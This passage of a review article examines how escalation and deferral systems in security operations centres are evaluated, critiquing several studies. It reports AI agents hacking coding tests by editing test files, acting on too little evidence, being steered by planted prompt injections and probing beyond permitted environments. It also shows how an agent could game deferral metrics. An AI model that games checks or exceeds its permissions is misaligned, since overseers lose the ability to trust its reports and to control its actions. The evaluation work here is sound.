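These totals are hard to compare, however. Jalalvand and colleagues matched the systems on the percentage of alerts processed (about 10% for L2DHF), but the mix of alerts seems to differ. L2DHF's 992 false alarms fit its 4.8% error rate on the 20,853 normal alerts it processed. The predictor alone made 2,068, which fits its 3.2% error rate on about 65,000 normal alerts, a tenth of the total. If so, the reported 52% reduction in false alarms came from counting fewer normal alerts, despite L2DHF's higher error rate on them. The same mismatch makes L2DHF's lead on medium alerts look smaller than the table suggests. The error rates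 on medium alerts were 0.6% for L2DHF and 24% for the threshold rule, although L2DHF's figure covers only alerts near the top of its list.

The most direct check for selective deferral would be to compare the predictor's error rate on deferred alerts with its rate on accepted ones. Jalalvand and colleagues could have done this because they had the true label of every alert, but their paper doesn't report the comparison. Ndichu and colleagues place the study in the lowest of their three tiers of evidence because its analyst feedback is simulated. The paper names and describes all three of its baselines, although Ndichu and colleagues criticize it for not disclosing them.

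### Real alerts and a limit on benign escalations

In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) tested models that decide which alerts to escalate to an analyst, which corresponds to deferring them. They trained the models on about 560,000 alerts from a working SOC at a large Indonesian telecommunications operator and tested them on 74,909 later ones, about half of which were threats. All the alerts had analysts' verdicts.

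Ghifiardi and Rachman judge a model mainly by its *benign-escalation fraction*, the share of escalated alerts that turn out to be harmless:

benign-escalation fraction = *FP* / (*FP* + *TP*).

*FP* is the number of harmless alerts escalated and *TP* is the number of threats escalated. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are threats, and the fraction equals one minus precision. Their strictest limit is 10%.

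Ghifiardi and Rachman compared a reinforcement-learning policy with two anomaly detectors, which look for unusual alerts. One, an isolation forest, finds alerts that are easy to separate from the rest. The other, an autoencoder, learns to reproduce harmless alerts and flags those it reproduces badly. The detectors use only seven features of each alert, and the 74,909 alerts have just 503 distinct combinations of feature values. Alerts with the same combination get the same score, so the researchers grouped them into clusters and ranked the clusters.

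The reinforcement-learning policy comes first when they rank clusters and last when they rank individual alerts.

| Method | Benign-escalation fraction, top 32 clusters | Precision, top 10,487 alerts | ROC-AUC, all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.000 | 0.497 | 0.488 |
| Autoencoder | 0.007 | 0.863 | 0.715 |
| Isolation forest | 0.041 | 0.959 | 0.713 |

ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen threat gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless alert, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The policy's top 10,487 alerts contained about 5,200 threats, as many as a random selection of that size would contain. Of these alerts, 6,774 were selected by neither detector, and only 28.6% of those were threats.

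Ghifiardi and Rachman argue that the policy complements the detectors by picking up a kind of threat they miss. The policy works from an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that summarises each alert. Almost none of its top 32 clusters are among the isolation forest's top 32, so one method might still catch an attacker who had learned to evade the other. Ghifiardi and Rachman also think the results for individual alerts are unreliable, because any cut-off falls within a group of tied alerts and the model has no basis for choosing among them.

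A sceptic would reply that ties at a cut-off can distort precision but can't explain the ROC-AUC, which doesn't use a cut-off. A policy that avoided threats would also have little overlap with a detector that finds them. The threat rate of 28.6% is worse than random selection, given Ghifiardi and Rachman's own base rate, although they write that it is still better. An analyst would read about 3.5 of these alerts on average to find a threat, compared with two alerts drawn at random.

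On the sceptical reading, this policy nearly fits the definition of a degenerate one. The last stage of its training rewarded it for keeping benign escalations low, and it scored perfectly. Yet if all missed threats are equally costly and analysts judge all alerts equally well, reviewing its top 10,487 alerts would prevent no more harm than reviewing the same number at random.

The cause may have been poor input. When Ghifiardi and Rachman gave both detectors the same embeddings, the detectors' precision also fell to about 0.51, while a reinforcement-learning policy trained on six simple features reached 0.716. The embeddings may contain too little usable information about which alerts are threats for any policy to learn much from them, whatever the reward.

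#### Inconsistent figures

Several of the preprint's numbers contradict each other, and some of the contradictions affect the main result. Ghifiardi and Rachman also ran a small trial in which four analysts reviewed alerts selected by the models. One part of the trial used alerts from the policy's top 32 clusters, where the benign-escalation fraction was supposedly zero, but only 43.3% of them were threats. Another part used alerts from clusters that both the policy and the isolation forest had selected. Ghifiardi and Rachman report that all alerts in this overlap are threats, but in the trial 39.6% were.

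A table of corrections shows that an earlier draft gave the policy's fraction as about 0.5 and reported that the policy met none of the limits. The change to 0.000 accompanied a switch from counting alerts to counting clusters. The preprint also marks a supervised model with a fraction of 1.000 as meeting the 10% limit and swaps the percentages of threats and harmless alerts. Until Ghifiardi and Rachman reconcile these figures, the 0.000 is weak evidence that the policy works. The 28.6% is also uncertain, though it agrees with the precision they report for the policy's whole selection.

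Another concern is that a single feature, the category that the SOC's logging platform gives an alert, predicts the analysts' verdicts with a ROC-AUC of 0.995. This could mean that the categories are excellent, that analysts tend to follow them, or that past verdicts shaped them. Ghifiardi and Rachman recommend an audit to check for the last of these.

The trial also shows how much real analysts can differ from Jalalvand and colleagues' simulated one. Three analysts reviewed the same 2,000 alerts, drawn from outside the models' top clusters, without seeing any model scores. They escalated 62%, 24% and 17% of the alerts, and agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. One found 99.9% of the threats identified in the original verdicts, and another found 4.8%. Because analysts can differ this much, the value of deferring an alert depends heavily on who reviews it.

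#### Threats that a precision limit ignores

The benign-escalation fraction counts only alerts that reach an analyst, so a model can meet any limit on it while missing most threats. Of the isolation forest's top 1,000 alerts, 999 were threats, but these were only 2.7% of the threats in the test data. The other 36,000 or so threats didn't affect the fraction.

Such a limit can also push a model to escalate mainly obvious cases. Suppose 1,000 alerts include 60 obvious attacks and 200 ambiguous alerts, of which 40 are attacks. If the model escalates only the obvious attacks, its benign-escalation fraction is zero, but it misses 40 attacks. If it escalates all 260 alerts, it misses none, but 160 are harmless and the fraction is 62%. Under a 10% limit, it could add only eight ambiguous alerts to the 60 obvious ones and would still miss about 38 attacks.

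Yet the ambiguous alerts are worth reviewing. If a review costs $34 and an error costs $1,000, as in the laptop example, and the analyst is always right, reviewing an alert with a 20% chance of being a missed attack saves $166 on average.

The fraction also counts some useful reviews as waste. If an analyst phones an employee who logged in from abroad and learns that she is travelling, the alert is harmless, but the review may have corrected a wrong verdict. But confirming an obvious attack counts as a success even if the predictor had already identified it and the review changed nothing.

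Other researchers limit missed threats instead. Ndichu and colleagues treat alert filtering as a problem of minimising the share of threats suppressed while still removing enough alerts to be useful. They report that production systems typically allow a filter to suppress less than 2% of threats. Kovtun, Huralnyk and colleagues limit both missed attacks and analysis resources in *Risk-sensitive decision-making in security operations center alert escalation under resource constraints*, and test their model on the same two datasets as Jalalvand and colleagues. A limit on missed threats is harder to satisfy by escalating only easy cases. It is also harder to check in a real SOC, because somebody has to find out how many of the closed alerts were attacks.

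### Attacks among the closed alerts

Some recent studies count how many closed alerts came from attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 agents on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario. The attack produced 225 of these alerts. The agents could search the surrounding logs before closing an alert or sending it to an analyst.

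Tsegai and colleagues tried five common ways of organising the agent's reasoning. The best closed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst closed 70.2%. The approach that sent analysts the fewest alerts, 8.5% of the total, closed 54.2% of the attack alerts. It would have looked the best of the five if judged by workload alone. They then designed a system in which separate agents propose, challenge and judge each decision. It closed only 3.1% of the attack alerts but sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

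They also define *negative predictive value*, the share of closed alerts that are harmless. For the approach with the lowest workload, this is about 89%, since about 122 of its 1,141 closed alerts came from the attack. Closing every alert in the sample would have scored 82%. In the SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, where about 0.01% of alerts traced back to a true attack, closing everything would score 99.99%. The measure therefore means little without the share of attacks that the system closed.

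Two detection rules, both triggered by errors on a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the benchmark and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would miss only 2.2% of the attack alerts and raise no false alarms. That is better than the multi-agent system, though someone would need to know in advance which rules to trust. The error rates may therefore reflect how the agents handle this one kind of alert more than how they handle triage in general.

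One attack can set off several alerts, and an analyst may need to see only one of them, so a closed alert doesn't always mean a missed attack. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* therefore counts both alerts and cases. One language model closed 31 attack alerts, and in 17 cases no alert from the attack remained in the queue. A fixed rule then allowed automatic closure only when the model was at least 90% confident and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. The rule kept 14 of the 31 alerts open and recovered 6 of the 17 cases, but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

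The confidence condition would not have helped with the study's two tuned versions of the small model, because both gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer. Only the risk condition offered any protection against their mistakes.

Some automated triage systems seem to do much better. *CORTEX* (2025) describes earlier work as reducing workload with few missed threats, but gives no error rates. That work includes AACT, which learns from analysts' past actions to close harmless alerts. Ndichu and colleagues list a 2021 system by Ban and colleagues that found 99.6% of the most critical alerts, but caution that the data came from a single organisation and that the features aren't public. Only a small share of the 87 core studies in their survey have any evidence from real operations.

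## How language-model agents decide when to escalate

In Jalalvand and colleagues' system, four classifiers rate an alert and a separate agent decides whether to defer it. A single language-model agent can search the logs, reach a verdict, decide whether to ask a human and write the summary that the human reads. Researchers who study such agents usually call deferral "escalation".

The rule *C*(*e* − *h*) > *c* still determines when asking is worthwhile, but the model now influences every term except *C*. The model's chance of error, *e*, depends on how thoroughly it investigates. The analyst's chance of error, *h*, depends partly on what the model includes in its summary, and a good summary can reduce the cost of the review, *c*, by saving time.

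Suppose the model investigates the laptop that sends data to an unfamiliar address at two in the morning. If it never looks up the address, it may wrongly decide that the transfer is harmless and be too confident to escalate. If it does escalate but describes the transfer as a backup in its summary, the analyst may well agree. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a wrong prediction did worse than people who saw none.

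Training on analysts' verdicts may not fix the summaries. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward based only on the final answer gives sound and invented reasoning the same score. Similarly, if the agent is rewarded when the analyst agrees, a misleading summary can earn as much as an accurate one.

### How sure a model must be before it acts alone

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured when eight language models act and when they escalate. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth task, on ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, was a side check. The six models that took it escalated at least two thirds of the dilemmas.

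The study assigns a cost *c*ₗ to the human labour that an escalation takes and a larger cost *c*ᵥᵥ to a wrong action. If the model is right with probability *p*, acting costs (1 − *p*)*c*ᵥᵥ on average, so it should escalate when

*p* < 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*ᵥᵥ.

This is the learning-to-defer rule with a human who never errs, which is true here by construction because the human's recorded choice counts as the right answer. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold for acting is 75%. A model that overrates its accuracy by 15 percentage points would in effect use a threshold of 60%. On a case where it is right 65% of the time, it would act at an average cost of 1.4 reviews (0.35 × 4), although asking would cost only one.

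A model may escalate rarely because it tolerates errors or because it thinks it makes few. To separate these explanations, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave the models a hint with each case, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers fitted a line to the escalation rates at different levels of accuracy and found where it crossed 50%, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

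The last column of the table, calculated from the thresholds, shows how many reviews avoiding one error would have to be worth for each threshold to be the right one.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Distance from 75% (points) | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | −22 | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | −19 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | +6 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | +10 | 6.7 |
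| GPT-5-nano | 91% | +16 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | +17 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | over +25 | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were always right. Model size is a poor predictor of how readily a model escalates. The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalates far less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

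The models had no information about costs at this stage, so these thresholds aren't mistakes in themselves. But a SOC that installs a model without telling it what errors and reviews cost gets whatever threshold the model already has. In the laptop example, an error costs about 29 times as much as a review, which puts the right threshold near 97% if the analyst is always right. Six of the eight models would act alone too often there.

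DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan applications and up to 27 points too high on some comments. Such a model would tend to escalate loan applications that it handles well and act alone on comments that it handles badly. Its log would look like one from selective deferral, even though no reward had encouraged that behavior. However, the estimates are indirect, and several models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose.

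#### What prompting and fine-tuning changed

In the next test, one error was treated as being as bad as four reviews. A decision counted as correct if the model escalated a case whose hint gave an accuracy below 75%, or acted on one whose hint gave an accuracy above 75%.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of cost | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Prompt states the cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
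| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Cost prompts alone had almost no effect on the Qwen model but improved GPT-5-mini by 11 points, although the paper's introduction describes them as having no effect. With both changes, the models still made the wrong choice on 21% and 13% of cases.

Fine-tuning worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of a review. The trained model chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which it hadn't trained on. Without the hints, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. It was then right about 84% of the time across all cost levels, but only 48% to 68% of the time when an error cost four times as much as a review.

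The training therefore taught the model to apply the rule but not to judge its own accuracy. A SOC would have to supply an error rate for each kind of alert, but selective feedback makes those rates hard to measure.

The study scores each decision, so it shows which cases the models escalated as well as how many. But the scoring uses the average accuracy for a type of case, so it doesn't show whether the escalated cases were the ones the model had got wrong.

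### Learning to ask at risky steps

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to ask selectively if the reward counts the harm from steps that nobody checked. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, trained an agent that chooses at each step to act alone or ask, while an overseer chooses at the same moment to trust it or check. A check can change the agent's action only if the agent has also asked. Both receive the same reward, which subtracts

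- a penalty *λ* for any unsafe action;
- a cost *c*ₐ whenever the agent asks;
- a cost *c*ₒ whenever the overseer checks.

If the next action is unsafe with probability *p* and a check always prevents the harm, asking and checking are worthwhile when *λp* > *c*ₐ + *c*ₒ. This is again the learning-to-defer rule with a perfect human. In a small simulated world with patches of lava, *λ* was 50 and *c*ₐ and *c*ₒ were 0.1 each, so asking was worthwhile at any risk above 0.4%, ignoring effects on later steps. Training reduced unsafe steps from about 15% to zero, while the rates of asking and checking fell from around 50% to 28%.

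Overman and Bayati's main experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant works with software tools. In one, it has to give guests access to a smart lock, but the instructions don't make clear who the guests are or how long they should have access. They trained two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters, one as the agent and one as the "human" overseer, and tested them on 30 scenarios kept out of training. Over ten runs, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer checked at 99.8% and 2.7%.

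These separate rates show which steps the agent escalated. An overall rate would not, because it would be the same for an agent that escalated equally often but at the wrong steps.

The result is encouraging, but the simulation makes the task easier than alert triage. The designers labelled the risky steps and their chance of harm in advance, so the reward could penalise an unsafe action whether or not the agent had asked. Asking and checking together always led to a safe step. The agent also decides from a written description, so its success depends on how clear the description makes the risk. In the worst run, the agent still asked at 19.3% of safe steps. At that rate, most of the alerts in the queue would be safe in a SOC with few risky alerts.

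Overman and Bayati also prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains by acting alone instead of asking can't make the human worse off. With a shared reward this is immediate, because any gain for one is a gain for both. They extend the result to rewards that each differ from a common reward by at most *κ* per step. The human's loss is then at most

4*κ*/(1 − *γ*),

where *γ* is the discount factor. If the human bears the cost *C* of an unseen error and the agent bears none of it, *κ* must be at least *C*/2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound allows a loss of 200 errors, so it offers no useful protection against a reward that leaves out accepted alerts.

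### Acting on too little evidence

Some security agents can respond to an attack but cannot ask a human for help. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) gave four language models control of the response to a simulated attack that starts with a phishing email and advances towards data theft. Each model has 15 steps to read logs, alerts and emails, isolate machines, block domains, reset accounts and submit a report.

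Each model played 40 episodes. GPT-5.2 took containment action in all of them and hit at least one wrong target in 82.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most restrained, taking containment action in 62.5% of episodes and a wrong action in 45%. An accompanying post, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), extends the test to eight models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rates in that test, acting in every episode and hitting a wrong target in 97.5%.

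Barnes calls these false positive rates, but they are the share of episodes with at least one wrong action, even if the agent's other actions were right. The four models in the paper took between 0.42 and 0.44 wrong actions for every correct one, so about 30% of their actions were wrong. These figures don't support the post's claim that an agent with GPT-5.2's rate creates more incidents than it resolves, though isolating the wrong server could still do serious damage.

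When the models acted, they did find the real threat, but they also acted against other targets. Only 38% to 54% of containment actions came after the model had fetched trusted evidence about the target. Restraint also did harm. Sonnet 4.5 contained nothing in 15 of its 40 episodes, and the attacker reached the data-theft stage in all 15.

This is over-action, not selective deferral. The simulator scored every action against the truth, but the models had no option to send a case to a person, so the test doesn't measure how many cases they would escalate or which ones. Rerunning the episodes with that option would show whether the models use it for the actions they now get wrong.

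The episodes also contain text that an attacker planted to steer the model. When the text resembled ordinary security material, it led the four models to take a compromised action in 15% to 25% of episodes. In a triage agent, such text could distort the verdict, the escalation decision and the summary all at once, so the analyst might not notice the problem.

#### A training run with a capped penalty

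Barnes also trained a small Qwen model on OpenSec's reward. The model gains 1 point for each correct containment and loses 0.5 for each wrong one, with a cap on the penalties in each category of action. It also loses 0.1 for every step, but there is no penalty for failing to contain the attack. Before the cap, a containment action raises the expected reward if its chance of being right is above 40%. Once the model reaches the cap, a further wrong action in that category loses only the 0.1 for the step, so acting raises the expected reward if the chance of being right is above 10%.

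After training, the model acted in 75% of episodes and took a wrong action in 70%. According to the post, the model was accepting the capped penalties to collect the bonuses. The reward does create that incentive, but Barnes compares the trained model only with GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 and doesn't report how the same model behaved before training, so the figures can't show that training made it act more often. The paper is more cautious and calls the experiment preliminary.

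### Exploiting a flawed test or reporting it

Coding experiments provide better evidence that language models exploit flawed rewards. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight recent models nine programming problems with faulty automatic tests, such as tests that rejected valid solutions. The models cheated in 23.6% of episodes, either by writing in known answers or by changing the test files. The average for all recent models would probably be lower, because Gomez chose models that cheated at least 8% of the time in screening and dropped six others. Gomez also cites *ImpossibleBench*, in which leading models exploited deliberately impossible tasks up to 76% of the time.

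Neither result isolates the effect of training. The comparison in *EvalSafetyGap* does so more directly, since exploitation became far more common after further reinforcement learning. Gomez reports a related finding from OpenAI's review of its July 2026 security incident, in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Over a training run that contributed to the model involved, attempts to probe beyond the permitted environment were rewarded and became more common.

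Together, these findings make it more plausible that training would teach a model to exploit a deferral reward, but they don't show that the model would do so by escalating easy cases. In the coding tasks, a model that cheats passes the problem, whereas a deferral agent gains from escalating easy cases only if its reward depends on which cases people review. A general-purpose model that a SOC installs with only a prompt has no such reward. If it escalates the wrong alerts, the more likely cause is a badly placed threshold or a poor estimate of its own accuracy. The coding evidence becomes more relevant if the SOC later trains the model on analysts' responses.

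Gomez mainly wanted to know whether models would report a faulty test if they had a formal way to do so. Some episodes included a tool for reporting to an independent authority, some included a written policy against cheating, and some included both. Another condition added only a brief instruction not to cheat. Each condition had 360 episodes.

| Condition | Episodes with cheating | Episodes with a report |
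|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | no tool |
| Brief instruction | 16.9% | no tool |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Policy | 9.7% | no tool |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% | 26.4% |

With both the policy and the tool, six of the eight models stopped cheating altogether, and only two Gemini models still cheated. The share of problems solved stayed about the same. The policy alone achieved roughly three quarters of the total reduction in cheating. The prompts that came with the tool also included the advice that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this advice from that of the tool.

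Of the 154 reports, 153 named the real fault. The reports also revealed faults that monitoring the models' visible reasoning had missed, raising the share of episodes with a detected fault from 38% to 48%. But even with both measures in place, the models sent no report in nearly three quarters of the episodes, although every problem was faulty.

The main limitation for deferral is that Gomez offered the tool only on faulty problems, so the study measures how often models escalate and whether their reports are true, but not whether they pick the right cases. A model that reported every problem, sound or faulty, would have looked excellent. Gomez included nine sound problems, but only in the condition without the tool or the policy. Offering the tool on those too would show how many needless reports a reviewer would have to read.

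Reporting also had no downside for the models, and they weren't competing with other agents. Gomez warns that a model writes its own escalation report and could in principle invent its contents, so somebody needs to verify them independently.

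## Measures computed from the system's own records

The log is the simplest independent check on an agent's escalations, but how much a SOC can learn from it depends on whether it also includes shadow predictions and the true answers for accepted alerts. A *shadow prediction* is the predictor's verdict on a deferred alert, which the system keeps for comparison but doesn't act on.

### Dashboard figures that favour easy alerts

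The table gives five familiar dashboard figures for the three policies in the 1,000-alert example, each of which defers 100 alerts.

| Figure | Defers hard alerts | Defers at random | Defers easy alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy on reviewed alerts | 90% | 98.1% | 99% |
| Agreement between analyst and predictor | 66% | 95% | 98% |
| Average review time | 10 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 1 minute |
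| Precision of escalations | 30% | 13% | 100% |

The agreement figures assume that each alert has two possible verdicts and that the analyst and the predictor err independently. The figures for precision, the share of escalated alerts that are threats, also assume that the easy alerts include 100 obvious attacks, which the easy-only agent defers, and that the hard alerts include 30 attacks. If the agent deferred harmless backups instead, its precision would be zero, so precision can help detect some easy-only policies but gives others high scores.

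None of these figures includes the 30 errors that the easy-only policy leaves among the accepted hard alerts, so targets based on them can do harm. For example, a manager who required 97% agreement would reject the policy that prevents 20 errors and approve the one that prevents none.

### The effect of review on deferred alerts

With shadow predictions, a SOC can compare the analyst and the predictor on the same alerts. Let *n*ᴅ be the number of deferred alerts, *m*ᴅ the number that the predictor got wrong and *h*ᴅ the number that the analyst got wrong. The average effect of a review is then

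(*m*ᴅ − *h*ᴅ) / *n*ᴅ.

The measure is 20 percentage points for the hard-only policy, 2 for random deferral and 0 for the easy-only policy. This calculation needs no answers for accepted alerts.

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* by treating deferral like a drug in a medical trial. They tested seven deferral systems on five datasets. On posts that might contain hate speech, humans were on average only 1.9 points more accurate than the model, but they were 29.5 points more accurate on the 10% of posts that the best system deferred. On photographs of galaxies, deferring more than about 30% of cases reduced accuracy, and deferring fewer brought no clear gain.

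These datasets have known answers. If a SOC instead treats the analyst's verdict as the truth, *h*ᴅ is zero and the formula gives the rate at which the analyst and the predictor disagree, which is 34% for the hard-only policy, 5% for random deferral and 2% for the easy-only policy. The policies are still ranked correctly, but the easy-only policy now seems to prevent two errors. A careless analyst would also inflate the rate by overturning the predictor's correct verdicts, as with Jalalvand and colleagues' reward. Having a senior analyst settle a sample of the disagreements would help correct for both problems.

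If a SOC has no shadow predictions, Palomba and colleagues suggest looking only at alerts close to the agent's cutoff. Suppose the agent gives each alert a score and defers those above 0.60. Alerts that score 0.59 and 0.61 should be similar, so a jump in final accuracy between them estimates the effect of review there. The method needs true answers for some accepted alerts, and it is a poor test for selective deferral because a small effect could mean either that the cutoff is well placed or that the agent defers only easy alerts. At a well-placed cutoff, review is only just worth its cost, so the effect should be small, about *c*/*C*. In Palomba and colleagues' four real datasets, many of these local effects were too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero.

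### Errors among deferred and accepted alerts

With true answers for accepted alerts as well, a SOC can measure how the agent divides the predictor's errors. Let *n*ᴀ be the number of accepted alerts and *m*ᴀ the number that the predictor got wrong. Then

deferral error ratio = (*m*ᴅ / *n*ᴅ) / (*m*ᴀ / *n*ᴀ)

and

error capture = *m*ᴅ / (*m*ᴅ + *m*ᴀ).

The ratio is the predictor's error rate on deferred alerts divided by its error rate on accepted ones. Error capture is the share of the predictor's errors that reach a human. Under the hard-only policy, the predictor errs on 30 of the 100 deferred alerts and 9 of the 900 accepted ones, so the ratio is 30 and the error capture is 30/39.

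The gain over random deferral also depends on the analysts' mistakes. Let *r* be the deferral rate, *M* the number of errors the predictor would make on all the alerts, and *H* the number the analysts would make if they reviewed them all. Random deferral at the same rate leaves (1 − *r*)*M* + *rH* errors on average. The policy under test leaves *m*ᴀ + *h*ᴅ, which is the team's total error. The gain is the difference:

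(1 − *r*)*M* + *rH* − (*m*ᴀ + *h*ᴅ).

In the example, *M* is 39, *H* is 19 and *r* is 0.1, so random deferral leaves 37 errors.

| Measure | Defers hard alerts | Defers at random | Defers easy alerts | Needs shadow predictions | Needs true answers for accepted alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect per review | 20 points | 2 points | 0 | Yes | No |
| Deferral error ratio | 30 | 1 | 0.24 | Yes | Yes |
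| Error capture | 77% | 10% | 2.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Team errors | 19 | 37 | 39 | No | Yes |
| Gain over random | 18 fewer | 0 | 2 more | Yes | Yes, and analysts' verdicts on a sample of them |

At a fixed deferral rate, the ratio and error capture contain the same information. The ratio is easier to compare between weeks with different queue lengths, while error capture better indicates how many errors humans don't see.

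A single day's figures are noisy. The easy-only policy defers 100 alerts a day, and the predictor's error rate on them is 1%. On any given day, there is a 37% chance that the predictor gets none of them wrong, which makes the ratio zero, and a 26% chance that it gets two or more wrong. A SOC would need to combine several weeks of data before drawing strong conclusions from a change.

The comparison with random deferral is also stricter if both policies get the same review time instead of the same number of reviews. The hard-only policy uses 1,000 minutes, enough for about 526 random reviews, which would prevent between 10 and 11 errors. The hard-only policy's advantage over random deferral then falls from 18 errors to about 9.

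Tariq and Guinan (2026), in *Routing Beyond Task Categories*, made such comparisons for a system that escalates biology questions from a cheap language model to other models. The learned policy answered 87 of 144 questions correctly. It beat a random mixture, which sent 5% of questions to one stronger model, by 1.35 percentage points, or about two questions. The 95% interval ran from −0.14 to 3.47 points, so the policy may have been no better than the random mixture. A simple rule that escalated every question the cheap model failed to answer got 92 right but went over budget. Escalating only a random share of those questions, to match the learned policy's cost, would have got about 86 right. Without matching on cost, the simple rule would have looked better than the learned policy.

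#### False alarms

A sensible policy can look bad on all of these measures when errors differ in cost. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alerts concern the servers that control every login in the company. The predictor errs on 2% of these, and each error costs $50,000. It errs on 4% of the other 900, where each error costs $200. If the analyst is always right and a review costs $34, the agent should defer only the server alerts, even though the predictor errs on them less often, because a review prevents an average loss of $1,000 on a server alert and $8 on any other alert.

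The deferral error ratio is then 0.5 and error capture is about 5%. The policy prevents two errors, while random deferral would prevent nearly four. Weighting each error by its cost removes the false alarm, because the policy prevents $100,000 of harm and random deferral would prevent about $10,700.

#### Empty ways to score well

An agent rewarded on one of these measures could often raise it without doing anything useful. Deferring a single alert that the predictor has certainly got wrong gives a deferral error ratio of 26 but leaves 38 of the 39 errors in place. An agent can also reach 100% error capture by deferring every alert. A fixed queue length prevents both strategies.

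A subtler method is to make the predictor worse. Joint training of the predictor and the deferral step, as in Mozannar and Sontag's method, doesn't penalise the predictor's mistakes on deferred cases. Shadow predictions on those cases can therefore be poor by design. Suppose the easy-only agent still defers its 100 easy alerts, but the predictor has stopped learning about them and now gets half of them wrong. The results are:

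- the deferral error ratio rises from 0.24 to about 12;
- error capture rises from 2.6% to 57%;
- each review seems to improve accuracy by 49 points;
- the policy leaves 42 fewer errors than random deferral with the same weakened predictor.

The team still makes 39 errors, as many as the original predictor made alone. A SOC could rule this out by calculating the measures with a separate predictor trained on every kind of alert.

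In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) argue against joint training for another reason. If analysts are unavailable, the predictor has to decide the cases that joint training allowed it to handle badly. Their fraud-alert system trains the two parts separately.

### Risk-coverage curves

The measures so far describe an agent at one deferral rate. Many agents give each alert a score and defer those beyond a cutoff, so a SOC can also ask what would happen if it moved the cutoff. *Coverage* is the share of alerts that the agent accepts, and *selective risk* is the predictor's error rate on those alerts. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage.

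If an agent defers alerts at random, the curve is a flat line at the overall error rate, which is 3.9% in the example. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this line as the baseline for judging confidence scores. At 90% coverage, an agent that defers hard alerts first has a selective risk of 1%, and one that defers easy alerts first has 4.2%. The gap widens as the agents defer more alerts. When the second agent has deferred all 900 easy alerts, the predictor decides only hard ones and is wrong on 30% of them.

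The usual summary is the area under the curve, or AURC, which averages the selective risk over all coverage levels:

AURC = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) / *N*.

*N* is the number of alerts and *R*ₖ is the error rate among the *k* alerts that the agent would accept most readily. A lower area is better. It is about 0.012 for the hard-first ranking, 0.039 for a random one and 0.106 for the easy-first one. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) recommended AURC because coverage determines how much work goes to humans, and the more common ROC curve does not show coverage.

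#### Criticism of the area

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to a few errors. An error on the alert that the agent accepts most readily raises every *R*ₖ, including those based on only a few alerts. With 1,000 alerts, that error adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking.

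AUGRC, a proposed alternative to AURC, counts accepted errors as a share of all alerts instead of accepted alerts only, and averages that share across confidence thresholds. An error made with the highest confidence then counts only twice as much as one in the middle of the confidence ranking. In a comparison of 13 ways of scoring confidence, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets. On one set of photographs, AURC gave a better score to a method that was worse both at classifying the images and at ranking its own mistakes. This was caused by a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Security alerts could well have the same problem, given how little the analysts in Ghifiardi and Rachman's trial agreed with each other.

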